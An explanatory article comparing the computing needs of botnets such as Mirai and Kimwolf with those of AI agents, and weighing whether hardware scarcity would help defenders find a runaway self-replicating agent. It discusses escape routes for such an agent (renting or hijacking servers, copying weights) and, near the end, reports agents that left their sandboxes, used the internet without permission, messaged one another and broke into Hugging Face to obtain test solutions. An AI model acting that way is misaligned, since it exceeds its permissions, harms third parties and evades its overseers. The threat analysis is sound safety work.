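# Computing needs of AI agents compared with botnets of hijacked devices

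## What botnets run on and what AI agents run on

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that carry out an operator's commands without their owners' knowledge. Some botnets consist of ordinary computers, but many of the best-known ones of the past ten years consist of Internet of Things (IoT) devices, which are everyday appliances with an internet connection, such as cameras, routers and TV boxes. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands and use tools over many steps. Botnet software and AI agents can both act on distant machines, and both could in principle run on hardware whose owner never agreed to it. They differ greatly in compute footprint, which is the memory, processing power, bandwidth and electricity a program needs to run. People disagree about how much this difference would help in finding and stopping an agent that had escaped its developer's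 control.

### How a device joins a botnet

*Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) calls each infected device a bot and the person in charge the botmaster. The botmaster reaches the bots through a command-and-control server. In the simplest arrangement, every bot reports to that server for instructions. In a peer-to-peer arrangement, the bots pass instructions among themselves, which makes the botnet harder to detect and shut down. In both arrangements, a bot waits for an order, such as an address to attack and a length of time, and carries it out rather than choosing what to do itself.

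The way devices join a botnet is best documented for Mirai, which appeared in August 2016 and whose makers soon published its source code. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs the process from that code and also analyzes more than a thousand captured samples. A device already in the botnet sends short connection requests to random internet addresses, looking for machines that accept Telnet, an old protocol for remote login. When one answers, the bot tries ten username and password pairs, drawn at random from a built-in list of 62. If a pair works, the bot sends the address and login details to a report server. A separate loader program then logs in, checks what kind of system the device has, and installs a version of the bot built for it. The new bot deletes its own file, disguises its name in the list of running programs, kills rival malware,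 and starts scanning for more victims while it waits for orders. It runs only until the device restarts. Each step takes at most a few short messages and a little text handling.

Besides guessing passwords, attackers can exploit flaws in a device's software, as later variants of Mirai do. Famera and colleagues explain that this is effective because a flaw in one device probably exists in similar devices too. Satori, a variant that exploited flaws in Huawei routers and in Realtek software, infected 280,000 devices within twelve hours of its activation. Criminals can also put malware on a device before anyone buys it.

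### What botnets do with the devices

Mirai became famous for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of bots flood one target with traffic at the same time until it can no longer serve its real visitors. Famera and colleagues report that in September 2016, 145,000 Mirai devices sent 1.1 terabits per second to the hosting company OVH. That is only about 7.6 megabits per second for each device, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream.

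Tushir, Sehgal and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of DoS Attacks on Resource-constrained IoT Devices*, measured how a denial-of-service flood affects the device sending it. They had one Raspberry Pi 3, a hobby computer with a 1.2 GHz processor and one gigabyte of memory, flood another for 60 seconds. Processor use on the sending board rose by about 10% with one common type of traffic (TCP) and by about 19% with another (UDP). Energy use rose by 36% with TCP and 38% with UDP. Memory use fell slightly, and the board had most of its capacity to spare. The traffic came from a standard network-testing tool rather than from Mirai, and many cameras have weaker hardware than a Raspberry Pi, so the burden on them would be heavier.

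Relaying other people's traffic probably needs even less computing power, because the hijacked device only copies data from one connection to another. Customers pay the operator to pass their traffic through the device so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. Website owners hesitate to block home internet addresses because real visitors have addresses just like them.

Advertising fraud relies on the same disguise. A hijacked device loads or clicks advertisements in the background, an advertiser pays for what looks like a human viewer, and the operators collect the money. One powerful server could load as many advertisements as a thousand TV boxes, but its visits would all come from one address and be easy to filter out.

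Cryptocurrency mining is an exception to this pattern, because it pays roughly in proportion to computation. Baammi (2018), in *Malware static analysis and DDoS capabilities detection*, lists it among the things botnets do. Alrawi, Lever and colleagues (2021) also mention it in *The Circle Of Life*, a study of more than 166,000 samples of IoT malware, alongside proxy services, the theft of login details and the deliberate destruction of devices. Hijacked appliances can therefore compute for their operators, though a camera or a router has little computing power. Operators also have a reason to limit how much of it they use, since an owner whose television starts to stutter might unplug it. Baammi points out that malware should go unnoticed and not interfere with its host, because its usefulness depends on still being there when the operator wants it.

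### Mirai, BadBox 2.0 and Kimwolf

Mirai began on August 1, 2016 and had infected about 64,500 devices within 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues tracked its growth with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses on which they recorded every incoming request. Mirai's requests carried a distinctive number in their headers, so the researchers could count the machines scanning at the start of each hour. The botnet held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, peaked briefly at 600,000 at the end of November, and had fallen to about 100,000 by late February 2017. Most of the devices the researchers could identify were security cameras, digital video recorders and home routers.

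Mirai's bots were weak machines on slow connections. More than half scanned at an estimated rate below 250 bytes per second, while the SQL Slammer worm had reached 1.5 megabytes per second, about 6,000 times as much. Antonakakis and colleagues caution that their figure is an underestimate, because bots also paused to try passwords and carry out orders. Together, the bots could still mount large attacks. On September 21, 2016, Mirai directed 623 gigabits per second at the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, the largest attack ever recorded on that site. A month later it disrupted Dyn, a company whose servers translate web addresses for Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and others.

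BadBox 2.0 is much larger, at over 10 million devices according to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), which calls it the largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs. Google published this figure as a plaintiff, when it sued the people behind the botnet. The devices run the open-source version of Android, without Google's own security protections. TechRadar's *Google sues alleged hackers behind BadBox 2.0 botnet* lists streaming boxes, tablets, projectors and car infotainment systems among them. Some devices were sold already infected, and others got the malware from deceptive apps. The operators used them for advertising fraud and, as Android Authority (2025) reports, to hide other criminals' activity behind the owners' home networks.

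Kimwolf combines flooding and relaying. In December 2025 The Hacker News (2025) reported that the Chinese security laboratory XLab had counted 1.8 million infected TVs, set-top boxes and tablets. XLab estimated that Kimwolf had issued 1.7 billion attack commands within three days that November. The malware can also forward traffic, manage files and open a reverse shell, a connection through which the operator can type commands on the device. By January 2026 the security company Synthient put the number of infected devices at more than 2 million, two-thirds of them Android TV boxes with no built-in security or authentication, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The operators also earn money from installing apps and selling the devices' bandwidth, according to SecurityWeek.

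Counting internet addresses can overstate the number of devices in a botnet, because internet providers keep reassigning addresses to their customers and one camera can appear under many. SecurityWeek reports that about 12 million different addresses showed signs of Kimwolf every week, while Synthient's cautious estimate was just over 2 million devices. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai's probes come from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, although the botnet never had more than about 600,000 devices at once.

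The kind of device has also changed. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces Kimwolf to an older botnet, Aisuru, which ran on Linux IoT devices from August 2024. Around August 2025, the operators turned to Android TV boxes. A box that decodes video and runs apps generally has a faster processor and more memory than the cameras and routers of 2016. The botnets did not need this extra power to flood targets or relay traffic, but it affects whether such devices could ever run a language model.

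Bot programs have stayed small. The usual Mirai program is some tens of kilobytes, according to the blog Security Art Work, which singled out one variant because it had grown to 1.6 megabytes. Other IoT malware seems to be small too. When Alrawi and colleagues gathered IoT malware from VirusTotal, a service to which people submit suspicious files, they set an upper limit of 30 megabytes. They found only seven larger files that any antivirus engine had flagged, and only one that five or more had flagged.

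### What an AI agent runs on

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which token is likely to come next. A token is a piece of text that amounts to roughly three quarters of an English word. The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what the function computes, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it requires the computer to go through all or a good part of the weights for every new token.

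A chatbot stops once it has produced its answer. In an agent, an ordinary program runs the model repeatedly. The program gives the model a task, picks out any command in the model's reply, runs that command, and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then produces the next command. A task may take dozens or hundreds of rounds, each of which requires running the model again. The surrounding program can be small enough to run on cheap hardware, while the model accounts for nearly all of the agent's computing needs.

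The person running a botnet makes one decision, and half a million devices carry it out without doing any reasoning. An agent works out each next step through inference, which is the part that takes the most computing power. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory to hold its weights. It also needs accelerators (usually GPUs), chips that do neural network arithmetic much faster than an ordinary processor. Most hardware of that class is in data centers.

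Who holds a model's weights determines where it can run. A closed model runs on the computers of its developer or of a cloud company that has an agreement with the developer. Users exchange text with the model over the internet but never receive the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable models this way. The developer can monitor requests and close accounts. An agent built on such a model cannot set up an independent copy of itself unless someone, possibly the agent, first steals the weights.

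Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as those the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes. The developer cannot shut down a downloaded copy or see what it is doing. An agent built on an open-weight model could set up a working copy on another machine without stealing anything from a developer, if the machine has enough memory and a fast enough processor. Almost no home device can run the strongest open-weight models.

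### The question for defenders

A bot takes up roughly 50 kilobytes and a frontier model roughly 500 gigabytes, which is ten million times as much. Almost any device with an internet connection can hold a bot, but almost none can hold a frontier model. People trying to remove Mirai faced hundreds of thousands of infected cameras and routers scattered over many countries, whose owners mostly had no idea that anything was wrong. The search for a runaway frontier model could begin with the much smaller number of places that have the hardware to run one. This scarcity gives defenders what may be called a detectability advantage. It is uncertain how large the advantage is in practice, and whether it would last if capable models became small enough to run on a TV box.

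There are three views on whether large models' hardware needs make AI agents easier to detect. The first is that they do, because suitable hardware is scarce and its owners would notice a heavy program they had not started. The second is that an agent does not need to own the hardware, because it can rent servers or break into them and then pass for another customer. The third is that agents are easier to detect for now, but small models running on consumer devices will eventually remove this advantage.

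## How much memory and processing power a language model needs

The hardware a language model needs depends mostly on the size of its weights and how fast a machine can read them from memory. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate for any model on any device. The estimate can be several times too high or too low, but the difference between a TV box and a data-center server is much larger than that.

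### Memory for the weights

A computer can store each weight with more or fewer bits. A byte is eight bits, so the rule for memory is:

bytes for the weights = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, often 4, but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The table below applies the rule to three sizes of model. The largest is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai's page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* lists it at 744 billion parameters. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their models' sizes.

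| Model | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |
| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 9 billion parameters | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger than the rule predicts. The hosting company FriendliAI offers a 4-bit GLM-5.2 that keeps some parts at 16 bits. The 4-bit parts also have an 8-bit scaling number for every 16 weights, which adds half a bit per weight. The scaling numbers alone would raise the predicted 372 GB to about 419 GB. Small models can also exceed the prediction. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a 4-bit model with one billion parameters on a single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. The file was 768 MB, compared with the 500 MB the rule predicts.

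### Memory for the text

A model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. For every token so far, it keeps intermediate results called keys and values, so that it does not have to compute them again for each new token. The store of these results is the key-value cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one stream of text at 16 bits:

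bytes for the cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × size of each head × tokens × 2

The first 2 is for the key and the value that the model stores, and the last 2 is the number of bytes in 16 bits. Layers are the model's successive stages, and heads are the parallel units within a layer that relate tokens to one another. Llama 3 8B, an older open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, so each token takes up about 131 KB. A text of 4,096 tokens needs 537 MB. At 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the cache reaches 17.2 GB, while the model's weights take up 4 GB at 4 bits each.

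The size of the cache depends heavily on the model's design. Llama 2 7B, which is slightly smaller but has more key-value heads, would need a 68.7 GB cache for the same length of text. DeepSeek's models compress the keys and values together, which according to Patel and Singh shrinks the cache to roughly a tenth of what the older design needs. A device with just enough memory for the weights can still run out partway through a long task as the cache grows.

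### Speed for a single stream of text

To write one token, an ordinary model uses each of its weights once, in one multiplication and one addition. The weights are far too large for the small, fast memory inside a processor, so the processor has to fetch them from main memory again for every token. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do this. Patel and Singh derive a ceiling from it:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

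A faster processor does not raise this limit. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) puts a modern desktop or server processor at about one trillion operations per second, with about 50 GB per second arriving from memory, so it could do about 20 operations on each byte it receives. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and requires two operations, or four per byte, so the processor spends at least four-fifths of its time waiting for data.

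Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center GPU, reads its memory at 3,350 GB per second. A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each has 4 GB of weights, so the H100 can run it at 3,350 ÷ 4, or about 838, tokens per second at most. A flagship phone reads its memory at about 77 GB per second, which limits the same model to about 19 tokens per second. A cheap TV box might read its memory at 6.4 GB per second and have room for a model with 3 billion parameters, which takes up 1.5 GB. It would generate at most about 4 tokens, or three words, per second.

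These figures leave out the cache, which the processor also has to read for each new token. When Llama 3 8B is working with 128,000 tokens of text, the processor would have to read 21.2 GB per new token instead of 4 GB. Even if the phone had enough memory to hold the cache, its maximum speed would drop from 19 tokens per second to fewer than 4.

Weak devices can also fall short of the ceiling because their processors are too slow. *LazyWeights* (2026) compares two of Nvidia's small computer boards. On the Orin Nano Super, the time per token depended on the number of bytes read, as the rule predicts. On the weaker Nano, it depended mainly on how fast the processor could do the arithmetic, so shrinking the weights saved little time. Many TV boxes probably behave like the weaker board.

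A device generates text much more slowly when the model does not fit in memory, because it must read the missing part from storage for every token. *LazyWeights* calculates this added time as the bytes read from storage divided by the storage speed. Suppose a TV box has 2 GB of memory free for a 4.5 GB model, and its flash storage delivers 100 MB per second. Reading the other 2.5 GB takes 25 seconds per token, so a fifty-word paragraph takes almost half an hour.

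Reading a prompt is faster than writing a reply. The model already has all the words of the prompt, so it can process many tokens each time it fetches a weight. Arithmetic speed then matters more than bandwidth. This is important for agents, which read much more than they write.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its weights for each token. Its layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists 78 layers for GLM-5.2. The first three are ordinary. Each of the other 75 has 256 experts, of which the router picks 8 per token, plus one more expert that every token uses.

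GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters per token. At 4 bits per parameter, the hardware reads 20 GB for each token instead of 372 GB, which raises the maximum speed almost nineteenfold. The model still needs 372 GB of memory because the next token may need different experts. Software can keep the experts in flash storage and fetch them when the router picks them, but the storage's speed limits each fetch. Patel and Singh know of no mixture-of-experts design that is practical within a phone's limits of roughly 8 GB of memory and 10 watts.

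These models therefore suit machines with plenty of slow memory, such as old servers. *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) describes a server that cost less than $300 and has two Intel processors from 2013 and no GPU. Findley used it to run an 8-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active per token. The server processed prompts at about 16 tokens per second and generated text at about 5.2 tokens per second.

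Each of the two processors can read memory at up to about 60 GB per second. If the model had used all 26 GB of its weights for each token, both processors together could have produced at most 4.6 tokens per second. Findley's result exceeds that only because the model didn't use most of its experts for each token. With 4 GB to read per token, the limit is 15 tokens per second for one processor and 30 for both, so the server reached between a sixth and a third of the limit. Part of the shortfall may come from the software, which was written for newer processors and had to use slower instructions on these.

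For a TV box, the design solves the wrong problem. The box runs out of memory before its speed becomes the main concern.

### Serving many requests at once

Data-center chips have a further advantage when they handle many streams of text together, called batching. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for one token in every stream, so it does more arithmetic per byte read and wastes less of its processing power.

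Patel and Singh list Nvidia's B200, a newer GPU than the H100, as able to perform 2,250 trillion operations and read 8,000 GB from memory per second. That is about 280 operations per byte, compared with 20 for the ordinary computer processor. With 4-bit weights, a single stream uses four operations per byte, so in principle the B200 could serve about 70 streams before arithmetic became the limit, and the ordinary processor about five. The B200 is 160 times as fast as the ordinary processor for one stream, and more than 2,000 times as fast when both serve enough streams to reach their arithmetic limits.

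Memory keeps real systems below these figures. *Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (2026) explains that streams can share the weights, but each has its own key-value cache, which the chip must store and read separately. *LIMINAL* (2025) calculates that a system needs at least 629 GB to support the very large models Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3. For 32 users with long texts, DeepSeek-V3 needs 762 GB and Llama 3 405B needs 1.4 TB. Even then, the hardware does only about 90 operations per byte with DeepSeek-V3 and 42 with Llama 3 405B, so reading memory still limits speed. In a mixture-of-experts model, different streams also use different experts, so the chip must read more of the weights than it would for one stream.

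A server with many GPUs can run dozens of agents with little more memory traffic than one agent needs. A hijacked phone has barely enough memory for a single agent, so each phone in a botnet would have to read the model's full set of weights.

### What different devices can run

The table below compares six classes of device. An asterisk marks a rough estimate based on common hardware specifications, and the starred counts are orders of magnitude only. The model sizes assume that weights can fill half the memory of a device its owner is also using, and three-quarters of the memory on a graphics card or GPU server.

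| Device class | Typical memory | Memory bandwidth | Largest model at 4 bits | How many exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router or camera | 0.06–0.5 GB* | 1–3 GB/s* | At most 0.5 billion parameters | Billions*; Mirai peaked at about 600,000 |
| TV box | 1–4 GB | 6–10 GB/s* | 1–4 billion | Over 10 million devices in BadBox 2.0, including some tablets and projectors |
| Phone | 4–12 GB* | Up to about 77 GB/s | 4–12 billion | Billions* |
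| Ordinary laptop | 8–16 GB* | About 50 GB/s | 8–16 billion | Hundreds of millions* |
| Gaming PC | 8–24 GB on the graphics card* | 250–1,000 GB/s* | 12–36 billion | Tens of millions or more* |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 26,800 GB/s in total | About 960 billion | A few million servers with several GPUs* |

The memory range for TV boxes comes from the off-brand models in a test Anthropic published in October 2026, as described in Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report. The phone bandwidth is Patel and Singh's figure for a flagship, and cheaper phones are slower. The laptop bandwidth is the *Pipeline-Native Transformers* figure for ordinary processors. The numbers for Mirai and BadBox 2.0 count only the devices each botnet infected, so they are a poor guide to how many routers or TV boxes exist.

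All of these classes except the server are "consumer hardware", but a good gaming PC has hundreds of times as much memory as a cheap camera, and its memory can be several hundred times as fast. Routers and cameras, the devices that made up Mirai, cannot hold a useful language model. TV boxes, which make up most of Kimwolf, can hold small ones. The 27-billion-parameter model from the first table needs one of the better gaming PCs, and GLM-5.2 does not fit on any of the consumer devices even at 4 bits.

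Patel and Singh report that flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola supported models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits in 2026, about half what the memory rule would allow. The phone needs the rest of its memory for the system, the owner's apps and the cache. A hijacker who wanted to stay unnoticed would face the same limit.

These differences between consumer machines limited an early prototype of AI malware. Clark recounts in *Import AI 432* that the security company Dreadnode built a program that runs entirely on the victim's computer and uses the small model Phi-3-mini to look for a misconfigured Windows service. Its developer wrote that the technique worked only on high-end workstations and on Copilot+ PCs, which come with AI hardware and a model already installed. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and needs only about 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so an ordinary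 laptop has enough memory for it but lacks an installed model and a chip that can run it quickly. An attacker could supply the model as a download of a few gigabytes, but the program would run more slowly and the infection would require much more network traffic than a Mirai infection does.

The classes of hardware also differ in how much electricity they use. A single B200 draws about 1,000 watts, so eight of them need roughly 8 kilowatts, several times what one household socket can supply, before counting the rest of the server and its cooling. A phone's chip is limited to about 10 watts.

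### How many tokens an agent uses

An agent's token count grows quickly because the model receives the whole history of the task again in every round. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the token use of eight frontier models on 500 real software problems, running each model four times on each problem. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn conversation about code. The problem that used the most tokens took on average about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Text the model had already seen made up the largest share of the tokens in every phase of the work.

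The software around the model also affects how much processing a task takes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of bugs that require changes in several places, the average input per bug was 91,800 tokens for OpenAI's Codex, 1.23 million for Gemini CLI and 1.61 million for Qwen Code. Failed repairs used more tokens than successful ones, over five times as many with Gemini CLI. A weak model on a hijacked device would presumably fail often, and much of its computing time would go into those failures.

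Most of the problems that Bai and colleagues studied would take a professional less than an hour. Only three of the 500 were estimated to take more than four hours, so any figure for longer tasks is an extrapolation. Suppose an agent works for 100 rounds and each round adds 2,000 tokens of commands, results and reasoning. The model processes 2,000 tokens in the first round, 4,000 in the second and 200,000 in the last. That adds up to about 10 million tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. This seems a reasonable estimate for a task of several hours, but the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower. Bai and colleagues found only a weak link between how difficult experts thought a task was and how many tokens it took.

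### How long a task would take

A device with enough memory for the cache has to process only the 200,000 new tokens. Suppose the model writes 50,000 of them and reads the other 150,000 as the results of its commands. The next table uses the speed rule to estimate the minimum time to write the 50,000 tokens, with one model that fits each class of device.

| Device | Model at 4 bits | Speed ceiling | Minimum time to write 50,000 tokens |
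|---|---|---|---|
| Router or camera | None of practical use | – | – |
| TV box (6.4 GB/s) | 3 billion parameters | 4 tokens/s | 3.3 hours |
| Phone (77 GB/s) | 8 billion | 19 tokens/s | 44 minutes |
| Ordinary laptop (50 GB/s) | 9 billion | 11 tokens/s | 75 minutes |
| Gaming PC (1,000 GB/s) | 27 billion | 74 tokens/s | 11 minutes |
| Server with eight H100s | GLM-5.2 | 1,340 tokens/s | 37 seconds |

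The models in these rows differ in how well they work as agents. A model with 3 billion parameters might spend three hours on a task and get it wrong, while GLM-5.2 gets it right. Saxton's one-billion-parameter model was allowed to control three household devices, but it switched on a garage light that was not one of them.

Actual times would be longer. Findley's server read about three times as fast as it wrote, so reading 150,000 tokens would take as long as writing 50,000. Including reading time doubles the times for the TV box, phone and laptop, but adds little for GPUs, which read prompts much faster. Findley's server also wrote at only a sixth to a third of its ceiling. If a laptop reached only the same fraction of its ceiling, it would need roughly 7 to 15 hours for the whole task. An H100 server would also fall well short of its ceiling, because eight chips that share one model have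 to keep exchanging results. At the speeds Findley measured, the old server would need a little over five hours, about as long as a person might take.

All of these times assume that the device can keep the full cache. At Llama 3 8B's rate of memory use, a cache of 200,000 tokens would take up 26 GB, more than any consumer device in the table has to spare after loading the weights. Models with compressed caches need much less, but a TV box would still run out of room. An agent on such a device would have to shorten its history or process parts of it again. Shortening can raise the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a case in which removing 38.4% of the tokens from tool output raised it by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra rounds finding out what was missing and reading it again. Processing the whole history again in each round would be far worse. At the 16 tokens per second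 that Findley's server reads, 10 million tokens would take a week.

Linking several devices provides enough memory for a larger model but slows it down further. Anthropic's researchers ran Gemma 4 26B-A4B across fifteen TV boxes and got 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that speed, writing the 50,000 tokens would take about a day and a half, not counting the time needed to read the results of commands.

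## The view that large models are easier to find and switch off

A few companies own most of the data-center GPUs that a model as large as GLM-5.2 needs. Some AI safety researchers conclude that people could find and stop a runaway agent built on such a model more easily than they can clear a botnet. To keep running without its developer, the agent would need hardware, a way to pay for it, and a copy of its weights on the new machine, and each of these involves someone who might notice.

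### The case for this view

An agent that rents a GPU server needs an account and a means of payment, and the provider can close the account. An agent that buys a server needs someone to sell it, deliver it and supply it with electricity. Mirai's operators needed none of this for their bots, because they hijacked devices such as cameras, which the owners had already bought and were paying to power.

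In 2024, AI safety researchers debated online how dangerous agents would be if they could earn money, acquire computers and copy themselves onto them without human help. One side argued that paying for compute is the easiest step to stop. It accepted that the crimes by which an agent might earn money are hard to prevent, but the agent would still have to spend the money on GPUs, and governments can regulate the companies that sell or rent them out. This side also argued that more copies could do more work but would be easier to find and shut down, because agents that spent millions of dollars on hardware would amount to a large criminal organization, which the police have many ways to detect.

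The same side argued that runaway agents would fall behind AI companies' models. The agents would have to evade the people looking for them while the companies improved their models with far more hardware. This would limit the harm done by undetected agents, though it would not help anyone find them.

Copying a large model's weights takes time and produces a lot of traffic. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, GLM-5.2 takes about 3.3 hours to transfer at 16 bits per parameter and 50 minutes at 4 bits, while a bot takes less than a thousandth of a second. A network administrator can set an alarm for a terabyte leaving a network that rarely sends so much. This argument is strongest for closed models, whose developers never intend the weights to leave, and weak for open-weight models, which people routinely download.

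Supporters of this view also point out that one company often runs thousands of copies of a model. If an agent depends on a closed model, the developer can stop every copy by refusing the agent's requests. If the copies run on rented servers, the cloud company can shut the servers down. Nobody had a similar way to shut down the Mirai botnet.

Finally, an owner may ignore a router for years, but a GPU server earns money by the hour and so gets regular attention. If an agent openly took over a data center, the owner could turn the machines off, wipe them and start again. To avoid this, the agent would have to take only a little of the capacity, which would restrict what it could do.

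### Who owns the chips

The research institute Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's AI hardware each large company owns. It counts in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

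The table below combines these shares with another Epoch AI estimate, that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The second and fourth rows show what remains after subtracting the published figures.

| Owner | Share of AI compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 25% | 5 million |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | About 46% | 9 million |
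| All Chinese companies | Just over 5% | 1 million |
| Everyone else | About 24% | 5 million |

These figures partly support the view. A government that wanted to search most of the world's AI hardware could start with five American companies, while anyone trying to clean up BadBox 2.0 has to deal with millions of households.

However, a company can own a chip without knowing what it is being used for. All of the five companies except Meta rent out part of their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. It estimates that the five leading AI developers used a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks about 16 million were in operation by then, so roughly 10 million were doing other work, such as choosing advertisements or serving other cloud customers.

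The last row of the table is also large in absolute terms. It includes smaller cloud companies and xAI, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a "significant minority" of the world's AI compute to owners outside its named groups. The figures cover leading AI chips, so they presumably leave out the graphics cards in tens of millions of gaming PCs.

They also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite US export controls, though the number is very uncertain. By its specifications, an A100 is equivalent to about a third of an H100, so even if all the smuggled chips had been A100s, they would have added up to more than 30,000 H100-equivalents in one year. The US government had strong reasons to stop these shipments but failed to do so. This is only indirect evidence about agents, because the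 smugglers had companies and business contacts, which a runaway agent would not have at first.

### METR's analysis of rogue replication

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, examined the hardware argument in a November 2024 analysis of rogue replication. It had expected the need for hardware to be a serious barrier, but concluded that it was not decisive and that authorities would find it impractical to track down hidden GPU clusters. METR's staff disagreed about whether rogue agents would ever reach 10,000 H100-equivalents.

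That amount of hardware would fill 1,250 servers with eight H100s each. Each server could hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, with room left for the agents' caches. At 20 agents per server, they would run 25,000 agents at once on only about 0.06% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025.

Electricity use would reveal a cluster of 10,000 H100s if it were all in one place. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws about twice as much power as its chips alone. The cluster would therefore draw 14 megawatts, as much as about 11,000 average American homes. Power companies know which customers use that much, which can help authorities find large clusters. Small ones are harder to find this way, because a single server would need only about 11 kilowatts, as much as nine homes, which is normal for a small business.

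The other side of the 2024 debate similarly distinguished between shutting agents down completely and limiting their access to GPUs. It doubted that governments could control every sale and rental of a server with eight H100s, since many GPUs were already in circulation untracked. But it claimed only that agents of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. It did not expect them to get as much as 5% of the world's GPUs, and it thought governments and companies could cut them off from most of the supply over time.

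Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as success for the defenders. Because hardware is scarce, defenders can probably keep runaway agents few compared with the models that AI companies run, but removing all of them is much harder. A more recent version of the optimistic argument includes a forecast that runaway agents will never hold more than 1% of the compute used for inference. If half of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation were doing inference, 1% would be 80,000, eight times the level that METR's staff disagreed about. The forecast could therefore be right even if there were a very large number of runaway agents.

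Some developments since November 2024 favor the defenders. The five largest owners of AI chips have increased their share, and AI companies have far more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million a year later. A rogue population with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have fallen from 2.6% of OpenAI's compute to 0.6% over that year, so it would find it harder to keep up.

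The agents have become much better at breaking into computers. In 2024, both sides had to guess how such agents would behave and how quickly anyone would notice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into other organizations' systems, and both companies published the dates.

### How long the laboratories took to notice

These agents were taking cybersecurity tests that their developers had set up, and none had escaped to hardware of its own. Nobody would have been surprised to see them using GPUs, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether an unauthorized model would stand out on someone else's server. They are a better test of how quickly a company notices that its own agents are misbehaving. This is easier for the company than it would be for most defenders, because the company runs the model and can read what the agents write.

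| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | 7–9 days |
| Earliest of the first three incidents Anthropic found | April | Late July | 3–4 months |
| Fourth incident Anthropic found | January | August | About 7 months |

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to stay in isolated test environments called sandboxes, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might have the test's solutions. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Fortune (2026) dates their entry to July 9, which would make the delay eleven days.

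Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, and announced on July 16 that autonomous AI agents had carried it out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk by OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack without realizing that its own agents were responsible. On July 19, OpenAI began investigating a break-in to its internal systems. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because the attackers had used them.

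OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. Around May 26, an internal team observed agents leaving each other messages on a shared service and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. The discovery on July 20 came 23 days after that decision and almost eight weeks after the first observation. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

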